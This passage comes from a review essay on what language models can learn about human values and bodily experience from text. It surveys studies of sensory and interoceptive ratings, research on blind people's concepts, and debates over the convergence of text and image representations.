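| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6 scales) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
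| Motor (5 scales) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

It is fairly easy for a model to agree with one person as well as another person does, because individuals' ratings are noisy. A model's rating resembles an average of many people's ratings, which is usually closer to any one person's rating than a second person's is. On how good or bad a word is, all four models agreed with individuals better than individuals agreed with each other. The failures on the sensory and motor scales are therefore more informative than the successes elsewhere. Differences in the amount of data probably don't explain these failures, because the sensory scales had only 105 pairs of people to compare, while the Glasgow scales had 22,730, and having fewer pairs makes it harder to detect that a model falls short.

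A second analysis compared how people's ratings and the models' ratings arrange words relative to each other. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but across all the senses pasta is closer to noodles. The two OpenAI models reproduced people's sensory arrangement almost as well as the non-sensorimotor one, and the motor arrangement much less well. The two Google models did much worse on both. The amount of sensory knowledge shown therefore varies widely between models, even though all of them learned from enormous collections of text.

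Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be weak because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body that moves. In either case, most of these errors have little to do with values. For example, one motor question is how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso, and a model could get this wrong without misjudging anything that people care about.

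### Whether images explain the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and both matched people more closely than the older text-only models from the same companies. The improvement was largest on scales that are closely related to vision in people's ratings. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

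Training on images would produce this pattern, but other differences between the models might too. Each newer model probably had more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), different training text and better training methods. The older models may also have had the most room to improve on the scales related to vision. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of images, because the companies disclose little about how they train their models. Training on images wasn't enough for Gemini to match people on any of the 11 sensory and motor scales.

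A cleaner test compares a text-only model with a version of the same model that was later trained on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. In four pairs of models, images raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, or 2.3 on average. These models learned from images only after learning from text, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from training on both together. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, answered 69% correctly, compared with 86% for people.

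Adding further senses has not obviously helped either. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video, on 3,611 words from the Lancaster Norms. GPT-4's ratings of how strongly people experience a word through vision correlated with people's ratings at 0.69, while GPT-4o's correlated at 0.44.

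Larger models can match people's sensory ratings much better than smaller ones, even when trained only on text. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 newer models to rate words on sensory scales such as colour, taste and touch. For Llama 3.1, which learned only from text, the correlation with people's ratings was −0.16 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.73 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 8B, another text-only model, reached 0.81, while a related model of the same size that also takes images reached 0.30. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could therefore have happened without images, although they may have contributed.

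### Listing properties of abstract words

The main experiments in *The Grounding Gap* test which properties language models list for abstract nouns without being told which aspects to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated, with language models, a study in which people read abstract nouns and wrote down whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind. Each model listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, and did this ten times. Another language model then sorted the properties into four groups: the senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social life, and verbal associations.

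The comparison uses the share of each word's properties that falls into each group, such as feelings. Suppose 40% of the properties that people list for "grief" are feelings, but only 5% of those for "theory" are. A model correlates well with people on this group if its own share of feelings rises and falls across words in the same way. No model's average correlation across the groups exceeded 0.37, whereas the estimated figure between two sets of people was about 0.97.

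The models also named fewer feelings and internal states than people did, and more verbal associations. Larger and newer models were no better. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored almost as high. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026, scored about 0.26. The models resembled each other more than any of them resembled people. The scores barely changed when people, rather than a language model, sorted the properties.

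Translation may explain part of the gap, because the people in the original study responded to German words and the models to English ones. But in a second experiment, based on a study with English words, the best correlation was also low, at about 0.36, compared with 0.91 between groups of people.

These human figures are for groups, which makes the models seem less like people than they are. In the second experiment, 0.91 is the expected agreement between two groups of about 30 people, and averaging over a group removes most of what is peculiar to each person. By the standard formula behind that figure, a single person's list would correlate with the group's average at only about 0.48. The best model, at 0.36, was still further from the average than a typical person, even though averaging its ten lists should have helped it, but this gap is much smaller than the one between 0.36 and 0.91.

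Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap specific to abstract words, because the models did better on concrete ones. But the best correlation for concrete words was only 0.53, while groups of people again correlated with each other above 0.9. The models seem to differ from people in what they mention about any word, and more so when the word is abstract.

### Knowledge that models use only when asked

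The same 21 models did much better when the researchers told them what to consider, by asking them to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion, morality and movement. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The main text of *The Grounding Gap* gives the agreement between groups of people as about 0.89, but the calculation in an appendix gives 0.78. If the lower figure is right, the best models match people's ratings nearly as well as a second group of people would.

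Larger models gave better ratings overall, and much better ones on the sensory dimensions. Ratings of emotion, morality and social content were already fairly good in small models and improved much less with size. Ratings of movement stayed erratic. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reached 0.88 on the sensory dimensions but 0.12 on movement.

How a model is asked can matter as much as its size. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between people's visual ratings and those of GPT-4o-mini, a small model. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found −0.08 for the same version of the model, using a different prompt and selection of words. They then trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The similarity between its arrangement of the new words and people's rose from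 0.19 to 0.72. Training on ratings of Dutch words raised the score for English words to 0.58.

The model probably already had most of the relevant knowledge and learned from the ratings of 2,358 words how to express it on the scale, since those ratings can't have taught it what people experience when they think of 1,572 other words. The benefit was narrow, however, as training on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions barely improved the model's ratings, even though both tasks concern the senses.

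Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside two of Google's Gemma models that tracked people's ratings of most dimensions, including some on which the models' own ratings were poor. The patterns appeared while the models were listing properties. The researchers picked the best matches from many candidates, so the correlations are probably somewhat inflated, but they too suggest that the models encode more about these dimensions than their lists include.

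The rating experiments are therefore better evidence than the listing experiments about what can be identified from text, because a list depends on what someone considers worth mentioning as well as what they know. A reviewer of care homes who never mentions dignity, for example, may still care about it. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the models' reliance on verbal associations to training that rewards predicting the next word. This reliance could equally come from later training, in which companies teach models to answer like a helpful reference work.

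The listing results matter more for how a system uses what it has learned. Suppose the old man's family asks a model to compare two care homes. It might discuss fees, staffing and inspection reports, but not mention that a man who can't turn over in bed will be in pain by morning unless someone comes to move him. If the family asked about this, the model could probably explain it well. A checklist would solve the problem only for the aspects someone thought to include, and people who could list everything that matters would have little need for a system that learns their values.

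The model would also need to use this knowledge unprompted when it infers people's values from their writing. The woman with the sister on the fourth floor may never mention her knees, and a model that considers sore knees only when asked about them might infer that the sisters had quarrelled.

### Colour, sound and the structure of concepts

Other research has shown that text contains a surprising amount of information about the senses. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, pitches, tastes and other sensory stimuli are. The answers correlated with people's in all six modalities. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral psychologists use to represent pitch, which places notes an octave apart close together. The human judgements of pitch and spoken consonants were new, so the models couldn't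 have memorised them.

The paper describes such results as a lower bound on what people could extract from language. If a text-only model recovers something, the text must have contained it. If the model fails, the text may still contain it, and a better model or a better prompt may bring it out. This is what happened with the sensory ratings, where large text-only models now do well and the text-only models of 2023 did not. (The lower bound applies strictly only to the older GPT models, because GPT-4 had also seen images.)

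Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. It therefore could not have picked up knowledge of the senses from human feedback, as the models in most other studies might have. The researchers gave the model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded the internal pattern it formed before producing the matching word. They used these patterns to predict people's ratings of things on 52 scales, such as how fast or how large different animals are. The correlation between the predictions and people's ratings was above 0.5 on 48 of the scales, with a median of 0.82.

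The patterns were less successful at predicting which of three pictured objects people would call the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68%, so the model achieved slightly more than half of the possible improvement over guessing. It did worst when people chose by colour or texture. People describing a scarf may write that it is red, but they rarely record the exact shade or how the wool looks.

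As with the values in Schwartz's circle, a learner could know exactly how similar every taste is to every other and still not know which ones people enjoy. It would have to learn this from other text, but people often write about what they enjoy eating.

### People blind from birth

People who have never seen also learn about colour mostly through language. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about why things have the colours they do. Their knowledge is patchier for details that people seldom discuss. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

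*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colours of other manufactured objects. This is encouraging for learning values from text. People have a reason to mention a colour when something depends on it, so conversation may cover the senses best where they matter most. But people also tend to leave out what everyone knows, such as that burns hurt, and this makes conversation cover some important sensations less well.

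Blind people also have knowledge that they don't use unprompted. In another study described in *Haptic Compensation*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did, though the two groups shared much of the same knowledge. Someone can therefore list different features and still understand the subject quite well.

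Writing can also hide such differences in experience. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* describes a 2009 competition in which visually impaired adults wrote about experiences involving senses other than sight. Their entries still contained many visual words, so a learner that counted such words might wrongly conclude that the writers could see. This is a small example of a lossy projection, though the rest of their writing would presumably have revealed the difference.

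Blind people are an imperfect comparison for language models because, as Yang and colleagues point out, they have their other senses. They can learn the size of a dog by touching it, and they know hunger and pain as well as anyone. Their case shows that language can make up for much of one missing sense in someone who has the others, but not that it can replace all of them.

### Direct tests of interoception

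Interoception is probably the most important of the six senses for values, and a few studies have tested it. In Xu and colleagues' study of 4,442 words, GPT-4 agreed with people about interoception nearly as well as people agreed with each other, while the other three models agreed with people much less. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o's interoception ratings and people's, compared with 0.71 between two groups of ten people. But they compared the model with the average of all 20 raters, which is less noisy than an average of ten. Two groups of 20 people should correlate at about 0.83, so GPT-4o probably did somewhat worse than a second group of 20 would have.

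GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave much lower interoception ratings than people did to some names of diseases, including leukaemia, psychosis and rabies. They gave higher ratings than people did to words that merely suggest emotion, such as "burden", "majesty" and "poem". Lee and colleagues think the models relied on definitions, and a definition of leukaemia mentions blood cells but not what it is like to be ill. However, very few of the human raters can have had rabies or leukaemia. The models disagreed with what healthy people imagine or fear about these illnesses, which may itself be wrong.

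Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, tested the connection between bodily sensation and a value judgement. They used data from 511 people who had rated the beauty of photographs and reported their emotions and bodily sensations. The models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered similar questions about the same 347 photographs.

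The models' average beauty ratings correlated with people's, although they were about 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale. For both people and models, beauty was positively related to joy and satisfaction and negatively related to disgust. People felt more in the upper abdomen when they found a photograph beautiful, and beauty wasn't significantly related to sensation anywhere else. Most of the models showed no such link and instead reported less sensation in the hands and feet.

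This difference may be partly due to how the answers were collected, since people clicked on a picture of a body while models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Training may also have contributed, because companies train chatbots not to suggest that they have bodies. Abe and colleagues mention a published principle for Claude under which it should prefer responses that don't imply it has a body. The models could also see the photographs, so the study doesn't isolate what they had learned from text.

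Even if we take the result at face value, the models largely reproduced people's judgements of beauty without capturing what people feel in their abdomens. This gap seems to matter little for predicting which photograph people will find beautiful. It would matter more for predicting how their judgement changes with the state of their body, for example when they are nauseous.

The experiment may also show that what people write about a feeling can differ from what they report while they have it. The models strongly associated awe with beauty, but people's reports showed no significant link between the two. Abe and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the association from books on aesthetics, which often connect them.

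### Pain, hunger and the exchange rates between them

No published study seems to directly test what language models learn from text about how much pain, hunger or fatigue matters to people. Yang and colleagues included words for hunger and fullness in a test of whether models can tell synonyms from opposites, but their main results combine these with words for other senses. A model could also know that "famished" is closer in meaning to "hungry" than to "full" without knowing what a hungry person would give up for a meal.

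Of these tests, ratings of how good or bad a word is come closest to measuring values, and GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's. Xu and colleagues call this scale non-sensorimotor only because the question doesn't mention a particular sense, and they acknowledge that emotion is closely connected to the state of the body. The result therefore suggests that a model can learn quite well from text which bodily states people like and dislike.

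But values also involve trade-offs, which such ratings barely measure. People might rate "toothache" at 1.8 on a nine-point scale and "kidney stone" at 1.5, yet pay a day's wages to avoid the first and several months' wages to avoid the second. A model could reproduce both ratings exactly and still give bad advice to someone deciding whether to have an operation. Text may contain the missing information, since people who have had both pains sometimes write about which was worse and what they would do to avoid it. Researchers could ask such people what they would accept in exchange for another day of each, and see whether a text-only model predicts the answers. They could also ask people who have had neither pain the same questions, to find out how much experience adds.

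Some evidence suggests that people can understand that pain is bad without having felt it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes earlier research on people with a rare condition that prevents them from feeling pain. When they watched others in pain, their brains responded in two of the same regions as other people's, and in additional regions where activity may reflect deliberate reasoning about another person's point of view. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, images of injuries distress such people. However, they have presumably suffered in other ways and can reason from that. Their brain activity and distress also don't show whether they know how much a toothache matters compared with missing a holiday.

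A person's bodily state may also change what they care about while they write. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with spinal injuries scored lower on concern for others than healthy people did, and concludes that chronic pain makes people less inclined to help. But this comparison can't by itself separate the effect of pain from the injury's other effects. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* tested 45 people with a fake painkilling gel on one hand. The gel didn't reduce their reported empathy for people with pain in the same hand, so the evidence for such effects is mixed. If these effects are real, bodily state is a hidden context, like the unrecorded instructions to annotators, because few letters mention whether the writer was hungry or had slept. It would be a coverage gap,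 since writers could easily record this information.

The strength of a sensation is harder to recover, because nobody can compare their own pain with someone else's. Abe and colleagues argue that people differ in how well they perceive their internal states and put them into words, so even a huge amount of text may not fully capture these states. Suppose two women each rate a pain as eight out of ten, but it is far worse for one of them. More ratings won't reveal the difference if each woman always uses the scale in her own way. Their behavior helps somewhat, since the woman in worse pain may give up a job she loves to escape it while the other carries on working, but the other may carry on only because she loves her job more.

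## Measurements of whether text and image models converge as they grow

Researchers can also learn how much text leaves out by comparing a model trained only on text with one trained only on images. If both learn to represent the world in the same way, text must contain much of what pictures do. It might then also contain enough about other things that people seldom describe in full, such as how comfortable they are. Several groups have tested whether the two kinds of model develop similar representations, and they disagree about what their measurements mean.

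### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models of different kinds are converging in how they represent the world. It treats a photograph of an event and a sentence about it as two projections of the same thing. A model trained on either kind of data does better if it captures the events behind the data, so larger models of each kind should represent the world more similarly. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things.

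Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer representations it could learn. Larger models are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

They prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. Some training methods make the similarity of two items $a$ and $b$ equal, up to a constant, to

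$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

the logarithm of how much more often they occur close together than they would by chance. For example, if umbrellas and puddles occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. This number is the same whether one counts photographs or sentences, so both models end up with the same similarities. Something like this seems to happen with colours. Huh and colleagues found that counting which colours occur together in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement of colours as a model trained on text, and both resemble human perception.

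The proof depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption. The reports about the old man's move to the care home violate it, because the same total could stand for different scores. Huh and colleagues raise this limitation by asking whether language can describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that when two kinds of data contain different information, models will agree only up to a limit set by the information the data share. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

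Belief in freedom of speech is a value for which text is a richer source than pictures, because people can write down what they believe but can't photograph it. Neither text nor pictures record a toothache directly.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues test whether a text model and an image model represent the same items as similar. They can't compare the models' encodings directly, because the two models encode their inputs as lists of numbers that differ in length and meaning. They give pictures to the image model and the matching captions to the text model. For each item, they find the $k$ closest items in each model and calculate the share of these *nearest neighbours* that the two models have in common. The score is the average share over all items.

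Suppose there are six captioned photographs and $k = 2$. One shows a spaniel on a beach. The image model places it closest to the photographs of a labrador and of a seal on a beach, while the text model places its caption closest to the captions about the labrador and a cat. The models share one of the two neighbours, so this item scores 0.5. Two unrelated models would score 0.4 on average, because each photograph has only five possible neighbours. With 1,024 items and $k = 10$, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

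Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was larger for language models that predicted text better and for better image models, which is the main evidence for the hypothesis. However, the scores reached only about 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

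The choice of data may have favoured agreement. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the computer scientist Alexei Efros notes that the pictures and captions in this collection contain very similar information by design. Efros had advised three of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis, and he later helped to re-examine it.

### Agreement in larger collections

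In a small collection, two models may agree only because there are few good matches to choose from. If only two of 1,024 pictures show cars, both models will probably pick the second car as the closest match for the first. In a collection of millions, the models might choose different good matches. The image model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the text model picks a caption about the same make of car.

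In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to a million items from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the web. They removed duplicates and measured agreement between the image model DINOv2 and the text model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours compared | Agreement with 1,024 items | Agreement with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
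| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 means that the models share about one neighbour for every 12 items, when they could share up to ten for each item. Agreement also fell as the collection grew for other pairs of text and image models, and for the original pair when Koepke and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words.

Two text models, or two image models, agreed on the single nearest neighbour between 35% and 62% of the time. Their agreement fell by at most half as the collection grew, while agreement between text and image models fell about fiftyfold. A large collection therefore doesn't always push the measure close to zero. But two text models receive the same captions, so they can agree perfectly about a picture even if the caption leaves out most of what it shows. This comparison alone can't show whether text and image models disagree because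 the captions lack detail or because the models organise the information they have differently.

When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection as it grew, the score stayed about the same. In a collection of 15 million items, 1% is 150,000, so this version mainly tests coarse agreement, such as whether both models group cars with cars and churches with churches. The original study also measured coarse agreement, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1%. Among a million items, stronger language models still agreed more with the image model at the 1% level, but this trend disappeared with ten neighbours.

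The score of 0.008 is still roughly 12,000 times what unrelated models would get, so the models share some fine structure. Koepke and colleagues reply to this kind of point that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They object to the claim that models are converging on one representation, and a score so close to zero is good evidence against that claim for the models they tested.

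*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of mismatched neighbours depends on how many items one model moves across the boundary between the ten closest and the rest. In a larger collection, this boundary lies closer to each item, so smaller disagreements can move an item across it. At least part of the fall therefore comes from measuring at a finer scale. The high score in the small collection and the low one in the large collection are both correct, but they measure agreement at different scales.

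The neighbour measure also has a flaw that matters for ordinary text, where one event can have many descriptions. Koepke and colleagues took a collection with one picture per caption and added pictures until each caption had 12. Agreement at ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, although two measures of the models' overall arrangement barely changed. A picture's nearest neighbours were now often other pictures with the same caption, while a caption's nearest neighbours could only be other captions, each with its own pictures. Koepke and colleagues treat the fall as a limitation of the measure, not as evidence that the models disagree.

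### Whether newer language models agree more

If the hypothesis is right, agreement should have kept rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for 19 language models from the original study and tested whether it predicted the agreement of 36 newer ones with DINOv2. They used the original Wikipedia captions and measured ability with six benchmarks. In the table, 1 means the line predicted agreement perfectly, 0 means it did no better than guessing the newer models' average, and a negative number means it did worse.

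| Benchmark | Ability tested | Fit of the old trend to newer models |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | Predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued on the benchmarks for text prediction and common sense. On the other four benchmarks, newer models scored higher than older ones, but their representations were no more similar to the image model's. Many models now get further training on instructions and reasoning, which might have moved their representations away from those of image models, but newer models without this training also departed from the earlier trend.

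A negative number shows that the old line no longer fits, but it doesn't show that ability and agreement are unrelated, because agreement that was still rising, only more slowly, could also produce one. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive relationship between general knowledge and agreement across 21 language models, using a newer image model. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative, and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 with those descriptions shortened to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length for this trend.

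Herbst and colleagues also found that agreement between text and image models had a correlation of 0.73 with performance on science questions, but no significant correlation with performance on arithmetic. They suggest that agreement reflects knowledge about the world, which helps in describing pictures, more than it reflects mathematical skill. If so, a text model could become much better at arithmetic without moving closer to an image model.

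These results conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues' set includes old and fairly weak models, so some of the correlation may come from the rise among weaker models, which Koepke and colleagues also observed. Both studies use models that anyone can download, because the measurements require access to a model's internal numbers. The largest language models in Koepke and colleagues' set have about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

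### Why longer captions helped only up to a point

A short caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. In the original study, Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised agreement between text and image models, as one would expect if missing detail had been lowering it. Koepke and colleagues took this much further by using a Google model to describe photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, at lengths from one sentence to more than 1,000 words.

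They then used rank correlation to measure how closely two models agreed when ranking pairs of items from most to least similar. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. Agreement between text and image models rose as captions got longer, but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, where it was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between image models.

Adding more detail did not keep closing the gap, which suggests that missing detail was not the whole problem. The text models did seem to capture the detail, since their measures of which photographs within a category were most alike correlated with each other at 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models also organise the same information differently.

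Suppose the captions describe a red Fiat seen from the front, a blue Fiat seen from the side and a red Ford seen from the front. A text model may treat the two Fiats as most alike, because writers usually say more about a car's make than the camera angle. An image model may group the two red cars instead. Both models are given the make, colour and angle of every car, so longer captions wouldn't make the models agree.

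Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simplified the representations. Keeping only the three main directions in which each representation varies gave a correlation of 0.75 between the text and image models. Adding the rest reduced it to 0.55. Between two models of the same kind, adding them reduced the correlation by at most 0.02, so the extra directions weren't just noise. The text and image models seem to share their broadest distinctions but differ in the finer ones.

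Missing detail in the captions may still explain some of the remaining gap. A model wrote the captions, and a 1,000-word caption can repeat itself or list objects without recording their exact shades and textures. The researchers also averaged the text model's numbers over all the words in a caption, which could blur details in a long one. Within a single category, agreement between text and image models reached 77% to 85% of that between image models, compared with 51% to 58% across the whole collection. This result fits the researchers' explanation poorly. If the models diverged mainly on fine distinctions, one would expect a lower percentage within a category, unless image models also agree less with each other there.

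Estimation error probably contributes to the disagreement too. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared different text models and found that they agree more about common words than about rare ones. This suggests that models represent rare words less precisely because their training data contains fewer examples of them. More data should reduce the disagreement caused by this imprecision, but not differences in organisation caused by what each kind of data emphasises.

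### Correcting scores for model size

Some similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. One is that some measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the length of the list of numbers that makes up each representation. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the team's university, Brbić asks why a measure should find any similarity between two random, untrained models.

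The other cause is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Each layer is one step in a model's processing and has its own representation of the input. Two models with 12 layers each require 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each require 2,304, so larger models have more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search over layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They treat this threshold as zero and rescale higher scores so that a perfect score is still 1. For example, if the original score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is $(0.40 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.20$.

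Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models, using the original Wikipedia data. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of overall arrangement, had a correlation of 0.86 with language ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. With greater language ability, the models had more neighbours in common, but the distances between items did not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local relationships between items but not necessarily on the overall arrangement, which they describe as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

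Koepke and colleagues object to calling the agreement that survives the correction "local". Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1% of the collection. When Koepke and colleagues looked at much closer neighbours in larger collections, agreement collapsed, so they interpret the surviving agreement as agreement about broad categories. Their objection seems right and changes how we should describe that agreement, but it doesn't undermine the correction for model size.

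*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether overall agreement disappears. It compares models by the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each. Larger models shared more of these links, even after the correction, but agreement was much weaker when the links also had to have similar lengths. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, much more than on exact distances.

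This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it appears. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the network mostly repeats the local measurement. But they also found that the correction can remove a trend that may be real. Layers differ in how high they score by chance, and the correction can subtract the chance score of a layer other than the best-matching one. In one family of language models, this turned a clear upward trend in overall similarity into a downward one. When Shi and colleagues prepared the data as in the original study and compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction after the correction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall arrangement.

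### From pictures to values

All of these studies compare models' responses to pictures or video with their responses to words, mostly captions, and none measures agreement about values. A photograph of a care home's dining room shows the tables and the food but not whether the residents feel respected, which a resident's letter might make clear. Low agreement between text and image models therefore doesn't mean text is poor evidence about values, nor would high agreement mean it is good evidence, because photographs and captions could leave out the same things.

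Agreement between models also doesn't show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't settle this, and that a stronger test would examine how a system uses its representations in a task. For values, the relevant task is making the judgements people would make.

Models that organise information differently may still support the same judgements. Suppose three care homes have scores for comfort and dignity of (3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 1). One model multiplies comfort by ten, so the first home's nearest neighbour is the second. Another multiplies dignity by ten, so the first home's nearest neighbour is the third. Both models still contain the two scores exactly, so anyone who knew the scales could calculate the same total for each home from either model.

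Results from real models also suggest that representations can be useful despite low agreement. Herbst and colleagues tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. With good captions, its text and image representations shared fewer neighbours than those of some separately trained text and image models, which scored above 0.3. Two models of the same kind scored around 0.5. CLIP is still widely useful, as Huh and colleagues point out.

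Differences in how text and image representations are organised may still cause practical problems. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* reports that no linear transformation can align the two kinds of representation inside models that handle both text and images. It conjectures that this is why such models make some surprisingly simple mistakes. A model might similarly contain the information needed for a value judgement but fail to use it when the situation appears in an unfamiliar form.

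Two models could also agree perfectly on which homes are similar while disagreeing completely about values. One could seek comfort and the other avoid it, because reversing every score for comfort would leave the pattern of similarities unchanged, as with Schwartz's circle. To detect the difference, researchers would have to compare the models' judgements about which home is better with those of the people who live there.

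## Arguments over whether more text and larger models can close the gaps

Between about 2020 and 2025, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Some researchers think a model could learn nearly everything about people this way. Others think some things about people can't be learned from any amount of text. The two sides often have different obstacles in mind.

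### What growth can and can't change

More text reliably reduces estimation error. It can also close a coverage gap, but only if someone writes about what is missing. Suppose one document in ten million describes how its writer lay awake in pain because nobody came to turn them over. A collection of a million documents will probably contain no such account, while one of a billion will contain about 100. But if people in that condition can't write and nobody writes on their behalf, even the largest collection will leave out their experience.

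Resolving an identification failure requires a new kind of evidence or a justified assumption. Larger collections of text tend to be more varied. For example, one that adds nurses' notes to reviews may contain the first report of the old man's comfort alone. But that report would help just as much in a small collection.

A larger model can also learn more from the same text, as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did with sensory ratings. The larger model can use evidence that smaller models miss, but its size doesn't add any new evidence to the text.

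### Predicting text by modelling its authors

The main argument for scale is that values affect what people write, so a model can't predict their writing very well without learning about their values. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made a similar argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that to predict the next word well enough, a model has to understand the reality that produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He thought a model could deduce all of these from next-word prediction.

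The two women in the earlier example took the same well-paid job, one for the money and one to please her parents. Suppose their employer offers a promotion in a distant city, which 90% of people with the first motive accept and 20% of people with the second. If the motives are equally common, a model that ignores them can do no better than assign acceptance a 55% probability. A model that infers the motive from earlier pages can assign 90% or 20%, which lowers its average prediction loss by about 0.4 bits per story. Training rewards every such improvement, so a large model with enough text will tend to learn to infer the motive.

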